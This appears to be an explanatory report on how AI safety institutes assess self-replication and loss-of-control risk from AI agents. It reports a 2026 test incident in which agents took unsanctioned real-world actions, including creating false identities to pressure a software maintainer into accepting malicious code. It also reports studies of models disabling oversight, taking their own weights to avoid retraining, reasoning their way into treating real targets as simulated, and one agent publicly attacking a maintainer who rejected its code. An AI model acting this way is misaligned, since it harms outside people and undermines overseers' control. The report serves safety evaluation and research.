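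A tester concerned with national security mostly wants to know what a hostile government, a terrorist or a criminal could do with a model. The danger comes from a person's intentions, and the model is a tool that makes the person more capable. The centre therefore measures how well models write attacks, whether they refuse malicious requests and how far Chinese models are behind American ones.

Loss of control is about whether people could still stop an AI system that was doing something they didn't want, even if nobody intended harm. It matters whether the system can pay for its own computers, survive attempts to remove it and act without being noticed.

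An agent could open a cloud account, pay for a server and set up a lasting copy of itself there without hacking anything. That would be a serious sign for someone worried about loss of control, but a hacking benchmark would not detect it. An agent that writes an attack for a criminal and stops when told to is a security problem, but the criminal still controls it.

The two concerns overlap when somebody deliberately releases a self-replicating agent. That would be a cyberattack by any ordinary definition, and defenders would face the same copies whether a person or the agent had decided to start them. So the centre wouldn't need a new mission to test for self-replication. Its list of risks begins with "such as", which means the risks it names are only examples. Palisade and Anthropic both demonstrated parts of the process in 2026, although under easy conditions.

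In September, after a series of reports about AI systems escaping their developers' control, Trump asked the leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact. As of the Associated Press's November article, the administration had not said how it would check whether they were doing so.

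## How the institutes describe the overall risk

AISI has given the most complete official description of the risk from self-replication, since its US counterpart focuses on national security. In 2025, AISI was fairly calm about existing models but more worried about later ones. Its tests led to a serious incident in July 2026, which provided new evidence about what agents will do without being told to.

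### AISI's position in 2025

In its April 2025 post on RepliBench, AISI wrote that models posed no immediate threat of autonomous replication, but that this could change rapidly at the current pace of improvement. It said the harms could range from a minor annoyance, such as a nasty spam bot, to costly cyberattacks. It called for early detection, careful oversight and robust safeguards, partly because the damage might be hard to reverse.

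A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot by switching off its own servers. If copies of an agent were running on other people's machines in several countries, many owners would have to shut them down, and any copy they missed might start the spread again. Even a spam bot could then be a nuisance for a long time.

The December 2025 Trends Report described a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over advanced AI as a worst case. AISI said this outcome was uncertain but thought it severe enough to deserve close attention. It treated self-replication as one ability that could help a system evade human control, and did not claim that self-replication would cause such a catastrophe by itself. AISI's judgement that models were unlikely to replicate in real-world conditions predates the 2026 experiments in which models completed the process under easy conditions.

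### Ability or motivation

The RepliBench post also offers a reason to worry about models becoming more capable. It goes roughly like this:

1. Independence from human oversight would help an AI system achieve many different goals.
2. In experiments, models have recognised this and tried to evade human control.
3. Therefore, the main barrier to this happening outside the laboratory may be models' lack of ability, and not a lack of motivation.

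If models fail to self-replicate only because they lack the skills, the danger grows automatically as they improve. But a model that also needs a motivation to replicate could gain the skills and still not do it.

Independence is more likely to be useful to an agent in long, difficult tasks, where it could run short of time or computing power. An agent that nobody can switch off has more time to finish its work, and one with extra computers can work faster, whether it is doing research or sending spam. Most tasks don't justify the effort. An agent asked to summarise a document would spend far longer renting a server and installing a copy of itself than writing the summary, and someone might stop it before it finished. Developers also train models to accept oversight, and a model that had accepting oversight as one of its goals could not achieve that goal by escaping.

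To support its claim about experiments, AISI cites research in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves out of human control to achieve a goal the researchers had given them. It also cites Anthropic's work on models whose training rewarded behaviour that conflicted with their values. Those models behaved deceptively and tried to take their own weights, apparently to preserve those values. This is good evidence that models can form such plans and act on them, but the researchers had built situations in which evading control would serve the model's goals, and such situations are probably rare in ordinary use.

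This evidence doesn't fully support the conclusion. A model might stay under control because it can't escape, because it has no reason to, or because it never gets the chance. An experiment that gives the model both a reason and an easy chance to escape can't show which of these keeps models under control in other settings.

One result suggests that motivation matters a great deal. In the experiment that Air and colleagues cite, Claude 3 Opus took its weights far more often after training on documents about its coming retraining than in the control condition. Taking the weights was presumably about as easy in both conditions, so ability doesn't explain the difference. But even the control rate of 0.5%, or one trial in 200, would be worrying for a model that people use millions of times a day.

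AISI's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on models' motivations for safety. It is a weaker explanation of why no model had escaped by 2025, and AISI said only that the main barriers "may" be about ability.

### Attempts without instructions

In December 2025, AISI reported that there was not yet evidence of models spontaneously attempting to self-replicate. This is weak evidence against the view that models lacked only the ability, because models that were motivated but unable might try and fail, and somebody would probably have noticed if this happened often. However, motivated models may not have tried because they could tell they would fail.

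It is hard to know how much to infer from the lack of evidence of replication attempts. AISI described a search of more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging, but no comparable search for replication attempts. Even a search of that size would probably miss something that happens once in a million runs.

The report's definition covers only unprompted copying, while RepliBench tests what agents can do when told to. The rise in scores therefore reflects greater ability and doesn't show that models became more likely to replicate on their own initiative.

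The risk of unprompted replication depends on how often models try and how often an attempt succeeds. RepliBench provides evidence only about success. Suppose one run in a million leads to an unprompted attempt, so ten million runs produce about ten attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the expected number of successes is 0.1. If the chance rises to 50%, the expected number rises to five, even though the models are no more inclined to replicate.

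The definition also excludes cases where a person tells an agent to replicate. The person then supplies the motivation, and the danger depends on the agent's ability to follow instructions. RepliBench is a better guide to this danger than to the one the report defines, and the lack of spontaneous attempts is not evidence that this danger is low.

### The incident of July 2026

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Their task was to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI had given them open internet access and switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity.

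AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. It found 19 actions outside the limits of the task, spread across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source software project. It created false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public became suspicious and tested the code in an isolated environment. The agent briefly had access to that environment, according to a diagram from AISI's technical report reproduced by Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger.

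AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all runs within an hour of the alert. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI has since scanned about 40,000 old test transcripts for similar behaviour.

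AISI's incident report doesn't describe any agent copying itself, and no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack AISI's own systems. The closest thing to replication was that one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used the accounts, so some of the first agent's work outlasted its run, and the 10 runs were not entirely independent of each other. AISI had started all of these agents, so none was a copy made by another.

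AISI concluded that the agents acted as they did to complete their task. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe it had to go beyond the task's limits to solve the challenge. However, agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. According to Out-Law, AISI had also not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do on the internet.

Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" because the agents had internet access and no cyber filters. These conditions let the agents reach real people, but they don't fully explain why some did, since the five other models had the same basic conditions and took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs.

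The incident bears mainly on the claim about motivation. Nobody designed the test to tempt a model into deceiving people, so the incident is a different kind of evidence from the experiments AISI cited in 2025. But the agents seem to have been trying to finish a task, with little sign that they were seeking independence.

This supports a modified version of AISI's argument. An agent can do something harmful that nobody requested just because it treats that step as a way to complete its task, even if it doesn't value its independence. It might copy itself for the same reason, for example if it needed more computing power. No agent copied itself in July, so the incident is only indirect evidence about replication.

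### Whether experiments predict behaviour in use

AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulations to understand whether Mythos 5 had thought the maintainer was part of the test (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*).

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 about this, it often answered that the maintainer was simulated and gave reasons that didn't support the answer. In one version, they stated that the maintainer was real and that the agent should not attack, but they still saw Mythos 5 call the maintainer simulated and attack. It also attacked in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm a real person. Every other model tested in the recreations except Claude Opus 5.5 did this too.

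All the faulty reasons supported the view that the maintainer was simulated, which would have allowed the agent to carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this a form of "motivated reasoning", probably in favour of completing the task. They recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said its surroundings are simulated.

To see how common the problem was, they tested eight models on 100 simulated scenarios. Each model had a hacking challenge with a specified target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, and the main reason it gave when it didn't go through with an attack.

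| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for not proceeding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
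| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two models responsible for the July incident rank in the same order in the simulations as in the real test. In the real test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 (3%). The comparison is loose, because the real figures cover any unsanctioned action, while the simulated ones cover only attempts to deliver malicious code. The researchers also designed the scenarios after the incident, so the simulations did not predict it. Still, they seem to reflect a real difference between the two models.

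A model may behave worse in a simulation than it would in reality if it realises that its targets are fake. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it is hard to know what its 32% rate would be against real targets. A model may also behave better if it recognises that its conduct is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned that it might be in such a test in only 2% of runs, but the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the newer models' low rates of bad behaviour are due to better training or to better recognition of tests.

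The reasons the models gave help in judging AISI's argument about ability and motivation. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly objected to the attack. If those explanations are accurate, GPT-5.5 mainly lacked the ability and Opus 5.5 mainly lacked the motivation. The researchers call this part of their results indicative, because models often gave mixed reasons, some of which were hard to interpret.

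A model that holds back because of practical obstacles may try more often once it can overcome them. Better abilities would then increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. This might partly explain why the rate rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 to the two later OpenAI models.

There is much less evidence from ordinary use. In August 2026, AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. Anthropic found four incidents in its own cybersecurity tests, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude then reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that an initial scan had flagged for signs of internet access, and found no other cases as severe. This suggests such behaviour is rare, at least among the transcripts Anthropic searched.

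In one case from ordinary use, an agent published a personal attack on a maintainer of the software library matplotlib who had rejected its code, in order to get the decision reversed, according to Anthropic. The case confirms the experimental finding that agents sometimes act against people who get in their way. The experiments don't provide a reliable estimate of how often this happens in ordinary use, and Järviniemi and colleagues note that their results may not apply outside cybersecurity challenges. An agent's willingness to attack a software project is at best a rough guide to its willingness to copy itself.

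### Testing without open internet access

After the incident, AISI tightened its security with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's cybersecurity agency. It had resumed most of its testing by 1 October. Its new real-time monitoring is meant to flag or block forbidden actions during a test. AISI also promised to do extra checks to confirm that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

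The biggest change was to internet access. It had been standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is, according to Anthropic. AISI had said in August that staff would have to justify granting access, and that it was building finer controls over what agents could reach.

In its October post on the incident, AISI (2026) wrote that test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. That is sensible given the uncertainty about models' motivation, because a secure test doesn't depend on guessing what an agent will try to do.

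AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also warns that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing models, and that risks now emerge earlier, during development. This matters for replication because agents that developers use internally start closer to the model weights they would need to copy.

The new restrictions make the cyber tests less realistic. A human attacker can download tools, so an agent that can't may fail a challenge it could complete in the real world. Its low score would then be weaker evidence of inability. Finer controls, such as letting an agent download software but not send messages, could recover some of the lost realism.

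Restricting access also removes one way to cheat, since some agents in CAISI's tests had looked up published solutions. If scores then fall, testers will have to work out whether they fell because the agents lost legitimate tools or because they lost access to the answers.

RepliBench should be less affected because it already simulates many outside services. The restrictions are a bigger problem for the realistic end-to-end tests that AISI wants to develop, which will need convincing substitutes for the internet. In one simulated run, Mythos 5 examined a security certificate and wrongly concluded that it had reached the real GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In another, it concluded that the site's contents were being generated on the spot and that the site must be fake. Järviniemi and colleagues tested three versions of OpenAI's models and found that each newer version was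 more likely to notice signs of a simulation, so test environments that convince current models may not convince later ones.
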